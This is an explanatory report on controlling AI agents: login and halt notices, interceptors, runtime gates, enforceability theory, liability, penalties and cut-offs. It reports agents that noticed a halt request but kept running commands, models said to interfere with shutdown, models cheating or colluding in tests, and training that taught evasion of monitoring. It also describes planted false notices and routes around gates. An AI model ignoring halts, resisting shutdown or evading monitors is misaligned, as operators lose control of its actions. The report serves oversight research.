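A server can also show a notice to an agent that has just logged in with valid credentials. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) defines a standard line of text for such notices, with four versions. The server uses "deny" to ask the agent to leave, "throttle" to ask it to slow down, and "warn" to ask it to acknowledge a caution and carry on. It uses "halt" to ask an agent already at work to stop.

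The login test asked agents to check how much disk space was free on a server, a harmless job, and displayed one of the first three notices as they connected. Each of five models had 20 runs with each notice. After a deny notice, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. In most runs, the open-weights Llama 3.3 70B produced garbled output and never connected. It saw the notice in only three runs and withdrew in none of them, but three runs are too few to show that it ignores such notices. With no notice, the five models finished the job in 98 of 100 runs, so the deny notice clearly caused the withdrawals.

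The milder notices had no measurable effect. The agents were right not to withdraw when they saw one, but none slowed down after "throttle" or mentioned a "warn" notice to its operator. A request to slow down may mean little to an agent that needs only one command to do the job.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, so Gemini's 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. The tested models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

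In an earlier and smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when its prompt contained only the task. When the prompt added that the server's owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four of five. Going ahead can be right in such a case because owners can make exceptions to their own policies, but the manager in the procurement test had no authority to waive a state regulation.

The agent can't tell a genuine authorisation from a false one, because both are text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, withdrew in both of its authorised runs. In one, it explained that the server's own notice was more authoritative than a second-hand claim in the prompt. This caution gives some protection against an attacker who invents an authorisation, but it also hinders an honest owner who wants a disk checked. Someone could also plant a false notice to drive agents away. A signed credential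 from the owner would be more reliable than having the agent guess whether to trust the prompt or the notice.

### Asking a running agent to stop

Stopping an agent mid-task was harder. Munirathinam asked agents to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, then sent a stop signal after the first or second command. In some runs the signal appeared at the end of a command's output, and in others it arrived as a separate message in the conversation.

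| Models and where the halt appeared | Runs | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat test, command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, command output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

The first two rows show that noticing a halt and obeying it are separate problems. An agent reading command output is looking for numbers and can pass over an unexpected line. When the same text appeared in the conversation instead, the agents mentioned the halt in all 20 runs. But they still ran about two and a half more commands on average and wrote their summaries before reporting that someone had asked them to stop. To obey, an agent has to rank the halt above its unfinished task, and a more prominent message won't achieve that if training has taught the model to finish what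 it starts.

The OpenAI models may have been wrapping up a short job rather than defying the halt, and the test can't be used to determine which. The difference matters little to an operator if the next command deletes a database. Gemini's result shows that a model can notice a halt and act on it, so the failure isn't universal. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, which is worse than carrying on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) discusses this problem.

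### Taking the decision away from the agent

Munirathinam then tried a method that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent works in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and the result goes back to the model. An interceptor, a small program outside the model, checked every result for the halt line and, if it found one, ended the loop before the model could choose another action. It works like a simple runtime gate, except that it reads incoming results instead of proposed actions.

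The interceptor stopped all 120 runs across six models, and it stopped none of the 60 runs that contained no halt. When the same models received only the request on the same simulated task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28, and the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100 runs. Those five included the newer Claude Sonnet 5, which is some evidence that the problem did not end with the 2025 models.

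The design guarantees a perfect score because the model gets no further turn once the halt line arrives, so the score is little evidence of how the models behave. The test mainly confirmed that the program worked with six real models without a fault. The program can't stop an agent running outside the loop that the operator controls, or one whose tool results never pass through the interceptor. It also creates a new weakness, because anyone who can place the halt line in something the agent reads could shut the agent down. An operator would need to check who sent the line before acting on it.

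## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

The interceptor that halted every test run only had to recognise one fixed line of text. A runtime gate's task is harder because it must determine whether each proposed action breaks a rule before allowing it.

### How a gate handles an order

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a $620 office chair, and the company's rule is "no payment above $500 without approval".

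1. The agent proposes the order. Nothing happens yet, because the agent has no means of paying by itself.
2. The gate adds the agent's identity, context such as how much it has already spent that day, and the policy currently in force.
3. The gate allows the order, changes it, blocks it or refers it to a manager.
4. The gate records the proposal, the decision and the version of the policy it applied.

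In simplified code:

```
on proposal from agent:
    id     = verify_credential(agent)
    policy = fetch_current_policy()
    order  = remove_unrequested_extras(proposal)
    total  = order.price + spent_today(id, order.shop)

    if id is invalid or policy bans order.shop:
        decision = BLOCK
    else if total <= 500 or manager_approved(order):
        decision = ALLOW
    else:
        decision = REFER to manager

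    record(id, proposal, order, policy.version, decision)
    if decision is ALLOW:
        pay(order)
```

The chair order goes to a manager. An order for a $480 desk with a $40 warranty that nobody requested goes through without the warranty. The running total is slightly stricter than the written rule, in order to catch an agent that splits a $900 order into two of $450. It catches the split only if both orders go to the same shop. A total across all shops would catch the other splits too, but it would also send many ordinary orders to a manager late in the day.

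An approval has to match the exact shop, item and price. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a $620 chair and use it to buy a $6,000 one.

The gate also needs to look up the policy each time, especially for agents that run for months. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Kaul and colleagues address this with two levels of permission. The owner signs a long-lived permission that sets the outer limits and the schedule but can't authorise actions directly. At the start of each cycle, the system uses it to issue a short-lived permission tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the company lowers its limit to $300 on Tuesday afternoon, an agent that runs every night will follow the new limit that night.

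### Electronic institutions

Gates predate language models. Researchers on multi-agent systems developed electronic institutions, in which a program stood between each agent and the shared system and enforced a predefined protocol for each role. In an auction, for example, the program would accept a buyer's bid while a lot was open and reject it once the lot had closed. Related work on "law-governed interaction" established the general principle that an external mechanism should enforce the rules, rather than relying on each agent to comply. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trace the robot gate in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* to both ideas.

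Checking actions was easier in an electronic institution than it is for a modern gate because the institution defined in advance which messages agents could send each other, so a bid was always recognisable as a bid. An agent built on a language model can write an email or computer code, and the gate then has to determine what sending the email or running the code would do.

### AgentSpec, AgentBound and VeriWeave Govern

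*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, an agent about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family must wait for the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan, although this last response relies partly on the model's cooperation, which a gate is supposed to make unnecessary.

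Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases. Excluding two categories in which the code never contained the requested flaw leaves 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. The rules flagged all 30 programs that used predictable cryptography but only 3 of the 25 in a category on side channels, which are leaks through indirect clues such as timing.

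In tests on household tasks, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action by a robot. With its rules in place, the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. If a person must confirm an action, the delay also depends on how quickly they respond.

The researchers wrote the rules behind these figures by hand for the dangers in the tests, so the figures show how well a gate can work when somebody has foreseen the danger. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code but were sometimes crude. The model turned a vague guideline about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant. Its rule for avoiding collisions made a driverless car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the researchers'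 rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

AgentBound, the system for which Kaul and colleagues designed their signed receipts, combines three sources of rules. The agent's permission limits what it may do. The owner's "constitution" adds conditions, such as when to ask a manager. A contract from the website describes what the action would change and whether it is reversible. If their verdicts differ, AgentBound applies the strictest. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount would still have to send every refund to a manager during a seasonal freeze if the owner's rules required it. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have reported no results, so we don't know how often it prevents forbidden actions, how often it blocks allowed ones, or how much delay it adds.

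Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate that also demands evidence. Releasing new software might require an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the release. Ten weak documents can't stand in for a missing ticket. The gate reaches its decision as follows:

- It denies the action if any matching rule forbids it.
- Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matches.
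- It allows everything else.

An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person instead of slipping through.

In 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave never allowed an action that it should have held back. The test cases used the same distinctions between evidence, review and denial as the gate, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Tests that removed one part of the gate at a time are more informative. Without the evidence check, the gate wrongly allowed the action in 28.7% of all cases, and without the automatic review of unknown actions, in 12.8%.

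The researchers also had two people independently label 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it sent 30 cases to review that both people would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report this as a 20% rate of needless reviews, which is 30 of all 150 cases. But only 80 of the cases were allowable, so VeriWeave held up 37.5% of the actions it should have let through. In a separate speed test, a decision took about 10 milliseconds on average.

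Gemma 4 31B, an open-weights language model, did better on the same 150 cases. It also made no wrongful approvals. Its four errors were sending one allowable action and three forbidden ones to a person for review instead of approving or denying them itself. It took 1.34 seconds per case, which is slow for a gate but hardly noticeable when someone is ordering a chair.

### Rules that blocking cannot enforce

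A gate can stop the purchasing agent from paying too much, but blocking alone can't make it pay a refund. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a general form of this limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule, without knowing what the program would do later. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, and not rules that something good eventually happens.

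To put this exactly, let P be the set of complete histories that obey the rule, and let σ be a history that breaks it. The rule is a safety property if every such σ has a point of no return:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is a number i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. The payment limit meets this condition. Once the agent has paid out $900 without approval, nothing it does afterwards can make its history lawful, so the monitor can identify the step to block. A duty to refund a customer "eventually" does not meet the condition because the agent could always pay later, so no step definitely breaks the rule.

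A monitor of this kind can store a record of earlier steps. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file, and it blocks every message after the first read.

Under the theorem, a gate that blocks every order enforces the $500 limit perfectly, because blocking extra actions never breaks a safety property. The ban on pouring had the same problem to a lesser degree. A high prevention rate is therefore weak evidence that a gate works well unless the researchers also report how many acceptable actions it blocked.

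Suppose the law requires the refund within 14 days. The deadline technically turns the duty into a safety property, because there is now a definite moment when a breach occurs. But a monitor still can't enforce the duty by halting the agent, because the deadline will pass anyway and a halted agent can't pay the refund.

Schneider recognised this problem with deadlines. Basin, Jugé and colleagues made it precise in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They showed that a halting monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, but not a duty to deliver within three time units of a request. When three units have passed without a delivery, the rule hasn't been broken yet, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The next tick of the clock breaks the rule, and the monitor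 can't prevent it.

Monitors that can add or withhold actions can enforce a wider range of rules, including some that are not safety properties, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). In their main technique, which resembles a database transaction, the monitor withholds a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then releases them once the series is complete and follows the rules. For example, if every payment must have a matching entry in the accounts, a monitor could hold each payment until the entry arrives.

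The gate could pay the refund itself on day 13 if the agent had not done so. It would then have to suppress any later refund from the agent so that the customer was not paid twice. The halting monitor could not enforce the refund deadline, but the gate can use that deadline to time its payment.

This works only if the gate has the authority, the payment keys and enough money in the account. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. A monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. It also can't fake sending an email and then wait to see how the agent handles the reply, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. A gate that can pay refunds is also a more attractive target for thieves than one that can only refuse payments.

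### When a robot is already moving

A robot's action takes time, unlike an online order that either goes through or doesn't, and conditions can change before the action finishes. In one AgentSpec example, a robot plans to fill a mug with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The rule stops the robot just before it pours, which saves the laptop but leaves the robot holding a full mug beside it. A blocked robot therefore needs something a blocked payment doesn't, a safe state in which it can be left without causing new harm.

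Qin and colleagues therefore combine a gate with a watcher that keeps checking during the action. The gate might let a robot pick up an object but reduce its speed and grip force because people work nearby. If someone then walks too close, the watcher can trigger a pause, a full stop, a return to an earlier safe position or a handover to a person. Each of the robot's skills comes with a description of whether and how to reverse it. To reverse a grasp, the robot releases the object and pulls back its arm, which is sensible for a cardboard box but dangerous for a pan of hot oil.

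Qin and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with 1,000 trials. The gate, which checks actions before they start, stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and rejected no authorised ones. They expect some false rejections in real use, where the boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions is less clear. The watcher, which monitors actions as they run, caught 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action. Two comparison systems that checked actions only beforehand caught none of these.

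The 61.3% figure is largely an assumption, however, because the researchers chose the watcher's probability of detecting a violation in each type of environment, and those probabilities averaged 60%. Detection was worst, at 24.8%, when a person came too close, mainly because the watcher didn't use that signal outside shared workspaces. Attempts to return to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills had no way to do so. A test on a real robot would be much more informative.

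### Ways around the gate

Like the interceptor, a gate affects only what passes through it. Kaul and colleagues say that AgentBound does not cover an agent that can reach outside systems directly. Schneider likewise assumed that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor.

Detecting every relevant step is difficult because a program may have many ways to do the same thing. A rule that searches code for "rm", a common command for deleting files, will miss a program that deletes them another way. Limiting what the agent can do without the gate is usually safer. If only the gate has access to the company's card number, the purchasing agent can't bypass the gate by typing the number into a shop's checkout page.

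Qin and colleagues prove that no command can bypass their gate, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else. Somebody has to check that assumption for every route through which an agent can act. If a gate covers only card payments, for example, the purchasing agent might still email a supplier and order a $900 chair on credit.

### Judgement and emergencies

Fixed rules can't easily settle vague questions, such as whether a message pesters a customer. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests using fixed rules for explicit prohibitions, a language model for ambiguous cases, and human approval for risky actions. The paper gives the example of an agent that answers customers' emails, but does not test the approach.

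Gemma's performance on the 150 legal cases is some evidence that this could work. But text that manipulates the agent might also manipulate a model that checks its actions. One precaution is to let the model make a decision stricter but never more lenient. It could then refer a suspicious $300 order to a manager but could not approve a $900 one. But the model could no longer waive the needless reviews that fixed rules create, which was Gemma's main advantage over VeriWeave.

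Emergencies are harder to handle. A gate can refer the $520 heating part to a manager, but if the heating fails at night, the manager may be asleep. The company could prepare for this by allowing repairs of up to $1,000 from approved suppliers outside office hours and checking every such order the next morning. That helps only with emergencies that somebody has foreseen. A general exception for "emergencies" would be risky, because a manipulated agent could invoke it at any time. For most purchases, it is probably better to err by waiting until morning, but this isn't true for a robot or vehicle if waiting could injure someone.

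The company also has to set the agent's absolute spending limit well above the amount at which the agent needs approval. In AgentBound, a manager's approval can't extend the agent's underlying permission, so if that permission ends at $500, a manager can't approve the heating part.

### Approval fatigue

Referring doubtful actions to people helps only if those people review them carefully. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many low-risk referrals may lead staff to approve them mechanically or bypass the gate. If VeriWeave's 37.5% rate applied to an agent that placed 200 acceptable orders a day, managers would have to review 75 of them needlessly. After a month of approving nearly everything, a manager could easily miss an order that should be rejected.

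The best remedy is to send people fewer cases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking the number of needless reviews, the waiting time, each reviewer's workload and the most common reasons for referral. They also suggest starting in "shadow mode", in which the gate logs its decisions but blocks nothing. If most referrals are routine stationery orders from a known supplier, the company can write a narrower rule before the gate starts delaying orders.

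None of these studies measured how carefully people review actions as the queue grows. When Qin and colleagues tested the human approval step for their robot, they generated the approvals at random.

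## Penalties and incentives for agents and their operators

Even a good runtime gate can miss some ways of breaking a rule, and tired reviewers approve actions they shouldn't, so some violations will get through. A penalty can discourage these violations only if whoever decides to break the rule expects to bear the penalty and would lose more than they gain.

### How large a penalty has to be

The standard calculation comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect it to serve them better than any other use of their time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is

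EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the penalty in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For an operator that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − pf. If g is how much more a violation earns than the best lawful alternative, and s is the penalty, then the penalty deters the operator when

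p × s > g

Suppose a company could make an extra $10,000 by letting its sales agent post fake reviews on a marketplace, and the marketplace catches 5% of such violations. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $10,000 / 0.05, or $200,000. It has to be this much larger than the gain because the violation goes uncaught 19 times out of 20.

Monitoring costs more than imposing fines, so enforcers can save money by catching fewer violators and fining them more. Becker shows that this minimises the total loss to society if offenders are indifferent to risk. It works less well on offenders who like risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty. Large fines also make false alarms more harmful, since a mistaken $200,000 penalty could ruin an honest company.

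### Operators that cannot pay

If the company in this example has only $50,000, it can pay only that much of a $200,000 penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty costs it $2,500 on average, a quarter of what the fake reviews earn. Raising the fine to $1 million would not change this. The marketplace would have to catch more than 20% of violations, or make sure in advance that the company had more than $200,000 at stake. If a court could also seize the $10,000 gain, the company would be risking $60,000, and a detection rate of about 17% would be enough.

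In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses this limit for accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, so they may take too little care, or take up an activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Large firms can have the same problem. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can't lose more than it owns.

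Copying the agent makes this worse. If the company uses twenty copies of its agent to commit one $10,000 violation each, it gains $200,000. The marketplace has a 64% chance of catching at least one copy, if detections are independent. But the company still can't lose more than its original $50,000 unless someone traces the other violations and recovers the gains, so further violations add no penalty once it owes that amount.

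Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the "judgment proof" defendant, who can't pay, from the "disappearing" one, whom nobody catches. Economists had used the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters for agents because larger fines can make up for a low detection rate only up to what the operator can pay. Better monitoring and identification work on poor operators as well as rich ones.

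### Should the operator or the developer pay?

If an agent's operator can't pay for harm the agent causes, the law could make somebody else liable, most obviously the developer. Employers are often liable in this way for harm that their employees cause. Shavell argues that making another party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the person causing the harm.

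The case for penalizing the operator is that it controls the agent's daily work. It chooses the task, tools and spending limit, and decides whether to install a gate. But an operator can't repair a fault inside the model, even if it can pay the fine.

A developer can repair a fault in every copy of an agent at once, and the largest developers could pay almost any ordinary claim. But developers lack control over how customers use their agents, and one that releases a model for download can't withdraw it from a customer who misuses it. If the law made developers pay for all harm, including harm caused by an operator's careless instructions, they might refuse small customers or stop releasing models.

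It therefore seems best to divide liability according to what each party controls. The developer would pay for harm from faults that reasonable testing should have found, and the operator for harm from the instructions and permissions it gave. Courts would need good logs to tell these causes apart. The developer could also be liable when the operator can't pay. This would give it a reason to check its customers, but even a careful developer would sometimes pay for an operator's misconduct. For driverless taxis, dividing liability this way is often unnecessary because one company is both developer and operator.

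The standard of liability matters too. Under strict liability, an operator pays for any harm its agent causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose an operator with $50,000 runs an agent that has a 5% chance of causing $1 million in harm, and a $2,000 gate would cut that chance to 2%.

- The gate prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying.
- Under strict liability, the gate saves the operator only 3% of $50,000, or $1,500, so it doesn't buy the gate.
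- Under negligence, if courts accept the gate as proper care, buying it frees the operator from all liability. That saves 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, so it buys the gate.

Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule induces proper care from some people who are too poor for strict liability to do so. This counts against proposals to make deployers of agents liable even without fault, at least for small firms. But negligence leaves the victims of a careful operator uncompensated, and it requires courts to know what proper care is, which nobody has settled yet for agents.

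### Deposits, bonds and insurance

Another solution is to secure the money before the agent starts work. The marketplace can hold a cash deposit from the operator and keep it after a violation, or another company can guarantee the payment with a bond. Either would have to exceed $200,000 to deter the fake reviews.

A company with $50,000 can't make that deposit, though it might find a guarantor to issue a bond. If the guarantor pays $200,000 and can recover only $50,000 from the company, the company still risks only $50,000, but the guarantor loses $150,000. The guarantor therefore has a strong reason to supervise the company's agent or to refuse the bond.

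Refusals would shut out honest small operators as well as dishonest ones. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies this trade-off. A minimum asset requirement keeps out people with little to lose, who take the least care, but also some people whose activity would do more good than harm. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the full possible harm. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude firms that could easily cover the expected losses.

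Deposits are also expensive for operators that never break a rule. At 5% interest, leaving $200,000 idle costs $10,000 a year. Someone has to decide when an operator forfeits its deposit. If the marketplace makes that decision and keeps the forfeited money, it profits from finding violations, so an independent body should hear disputes.

Insurance spreads the cost of harm over many operators. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, they expect to lose only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000. That is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000, so they might drop an activity that isn't worth the risk.

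Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then takes $500 off the premium, whereas it would have saved the uninsured person only $100. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium stays the same however careless the customer is, and compulsory cover can reduce care. An insurer could check fairly easily that an agent runs behind a gate, but would find it much harder to tell whether managers read the orders they approve.

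Insurance is also better for accidents than for deliberate violations. It makes sense for a taxi that might hit a cyclist, but a policy that paid the $200,000 penalty for fake reviews would make the reviews profitable again.

### Bans and new identities

A marketplace can ban a violator without collecting money from anyone. But a ban costs the violator at most the price of returning under a new identity. If that price is c, the chance of detection is p, and the gain from the violation is g, the ban can deter the violation only when p × c > g. Suppose a new account costs $20, including the time to set it up. At a 5% detection rate, the ban can deter only violations worth less than $1. Perfect detection would raise that limit to $20.

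Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and drove her away, she joined others with new stories. People often respond to this risk by distrusting newcomers. On eBay, for instance, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. This distrust makes a good record valuable and puts anyone who starts over at a disadvantage, so people have a reason to keep their existing identity.

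The drawback is that honest newcomers face the same penalty as returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick model this as a repeated game in which two strangers meet each round and each can cooperate or cheat. They prove that when identities are free and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers "pay their dues". If a share α of the players leaves each round, the dues waste about α / (2 − α) of what full cooperation would have produced. The loss is only 0.5% if players stay for 100 rounds on average, but about 14% if they stay for four. It would therefore be large in markets full of agents that operators create for one job and then delete.

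The marketplace could charge an entry fee instead. The fee would have to exceed $200,000 to deter the fake reviews and, unlike a deposit, would not be refunded. Any fee large enough to deter rich cheats will tend to exclude poor but honest participants.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given marketplace. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies a pseudonym without learning which one it has certified. The person can trade privately, but can get around a ban only by returning without a certificate, which other traders would treat as a warning sign. For agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, because replacing an agent takes seconds. The intermediary would also need to find out who controls each company, or a banned operator could register a new company and get another certificate.

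### Can penalties work on the agent itself?

An agent that owns no money can still be penalised in other ways. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists deductions from the reward signal that shapes an agent's behaviour, loss of tools or shared memory, and exclusion from the network where it deals with other agents. Taking away a payment tool prevents further payments whatever the agent's goals, but the threat of losing it deters the agent only if the agent anticipates the loss and changes its behaviour to avoid it.

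Some older agents were designed to weigh penalties. Yan and colleagues describe one framework in which a self-interested agent compares the expected value of obeying a rule with that of breaking it, taking into account how severe the sanction is and how likely it is to be detected. A large enough sanction deters such an agent because its programmers built it to make this comparison.

Language models are less predictable. In the procurement test by Okamoto and colleagues, the fine should have been too small to deter a model that only compared costs, yet five of the twelve models always obeyed the rule they were commanded to follow. Others may have treated the fine as a price. The researchers compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

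In another version, the prompt said that certification was optional but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, three times the saving. The cheap vendor was now probably the more expensive choice. Four models chose a certified vendor every time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18% of runs and GLM 4.7 Flash in 27%. The uncertified vendors' better quality and faster delivery may explain part of this, but at least some of the twelve models were probably not comparing p × s with g.

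*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI models, found a similar split. A deterrent cue cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen. Earlier in the study, those two models had cited deterrence most often when they refused to cheat. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's own account of whether a penalty would deter it.

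Agents may also be poor at punishing each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot. In one version, they could pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions. This option helps sustain cooperation among people, but it produced no gain among the agents at any model size tested. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, before anyone had a history to punish.

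Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that this may teach a model to evade detection unless developers keep the signal they penalise separate from the one they monitor. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that grading pressure on a model's reasoning "substantially damaged" the company's ability to monitor one line of models.

### Fines in a simulated market

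The best evidence that declared sanctions can change the behaviour of language models comes from an experiment on collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had models run two competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices, quantities and profits, but couldn't talk to each other. The firms could still collude if each left one product to the other.

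The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each firm's specialisation and each product's market concentration with the levels expected if the firms competed. A run could score 4, meaning severe collusion, if a firm was more than two and a half times as specialised as it would be under competition. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions.

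| Condition | Mean collusion tier | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with declared sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring with sanctions reduced the mean tier in all six pairings.

A program watched for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or both firms changing output together, and moved firms between publicly declared states. A firm began as "active" and faced graduated sanctions, which grew as violations continued. The first was a warning, which carried no fine. The next were fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last was suspension, which forced the firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

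Firms could also recover their good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm earned a credit after two consecutive clean rounds, which it could use to lower its fine by one level. It then passed through a short "rehabilitated" state before becoming active again. The program gave no relief while the market remained too concentrated. Without a chance to recover, a firm already losing all its profit would have had little reason to stop colluding.

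Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It withheld another 244 suspensions because the firm hadn't shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row. That requirement was sensible because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with Becker's logic that expected sanctions must outweigh the extra profit from collusion. But the firms under sanctions also received a notice in their prompt every round. It listed their current status and any penalties so far, and included advice on how to recover: "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation." This advice nearly describes how to get a low collusion score, so the models may have followed it without weighing the fines.

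The written prohibition is some evidence against this explanation, because it also banned specialising in one product while leaving others to a competitor, yet it barely helped. But the prohibition was a fixed list of forbidden conduct, while the notices changed with the firm's behaviour and recommended a specific remedy. A model might fail to follow a general ban but still change its behaviour when told it is under review and needs one more clean round.

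Two further conditions would help settle the question: one in which firms receive the same notices but keep their money, and one in which the program deducts fines without giving advice. If the notices worked just as well alone, a marketplace could get most of the benefit without collecting fines, at least until an operator noticed that the fines were fake and told its agent to ignore them. If the fines were essential, the results would depend heavily on detection. The program saw every quantity that both firms produced, but a real marketplace that caught 5% of violations would need far larger penalties and operators able to pay them.

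## Cutting off agents on digital platforms

In the simulated market, a suspension always took effect because one program controlled both firms' output. A real agent relies on several companies, and each can cut off only its own service. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

The table runs from the narrowest cut to the widest. The times are rough, and they start when somebody decides to act.

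| What is cut off | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | The operator or the website | Seconds | Very little | The agent, which can log in again |
| Account | The website | Seconds to minutes | Anyone else using the account | Orders already placed, other accounts |
| Credential | Its issuer | At once, or when it expires | Every program that shares it | Other credentials, delegated tasks |
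| Website or tool | Its owner | Minutes, once it recognises the agent | Lawful agents that look similar | The agent's work on other sites |
| Model | The company hosting it | Minutes | The operator's other uses of it | The same agent with another model |
| Cloud server | The cloud company | Minutes | Other programs on that server | Copies on other servers |
| Chip (proposed) | Whoever issues its licences | Probably hours or days | All other work on the chip | Older chips with no off-switch |
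| Network or power | The data centre or network company | Seconds to hours | Everyone else who relies on it | Saved copies, machines elsewhere |

### Sessions, accounts and credentials

Ending a session logs the agent out. This is a good way to interrupt a mistake, but an agent that still has its password can log in again a second later. Suspending the account prevents that, but it also locks out any company staff who order through the same account, so it is sensible to give the agent its own. A desk that the agent ordered the day before the suspension will still arrive unless somebody cancels the order.

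Credential revocation means cancelling the keys, tokens or certificates that let an agent use a system. How fast it works depends on how websites check credentials. Some check with the issuer on every request, so a revoked token fails immediately. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry date, which is quicker, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires. An agent that places an order every two minutes could place up to 30 more after its one-hour token is revoked. A five-minute token would reduce that to two or three, but the agent would have to renew it 12 times an hour and would stop working whenever the issuer had a fault.

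Revoking tokens one at a time fails if an agent has stolen the key that signs them, because the agent can make new ones. The issuer has to replace the key, and every legitimate program that holds a token signed with the old key then needs a new token.

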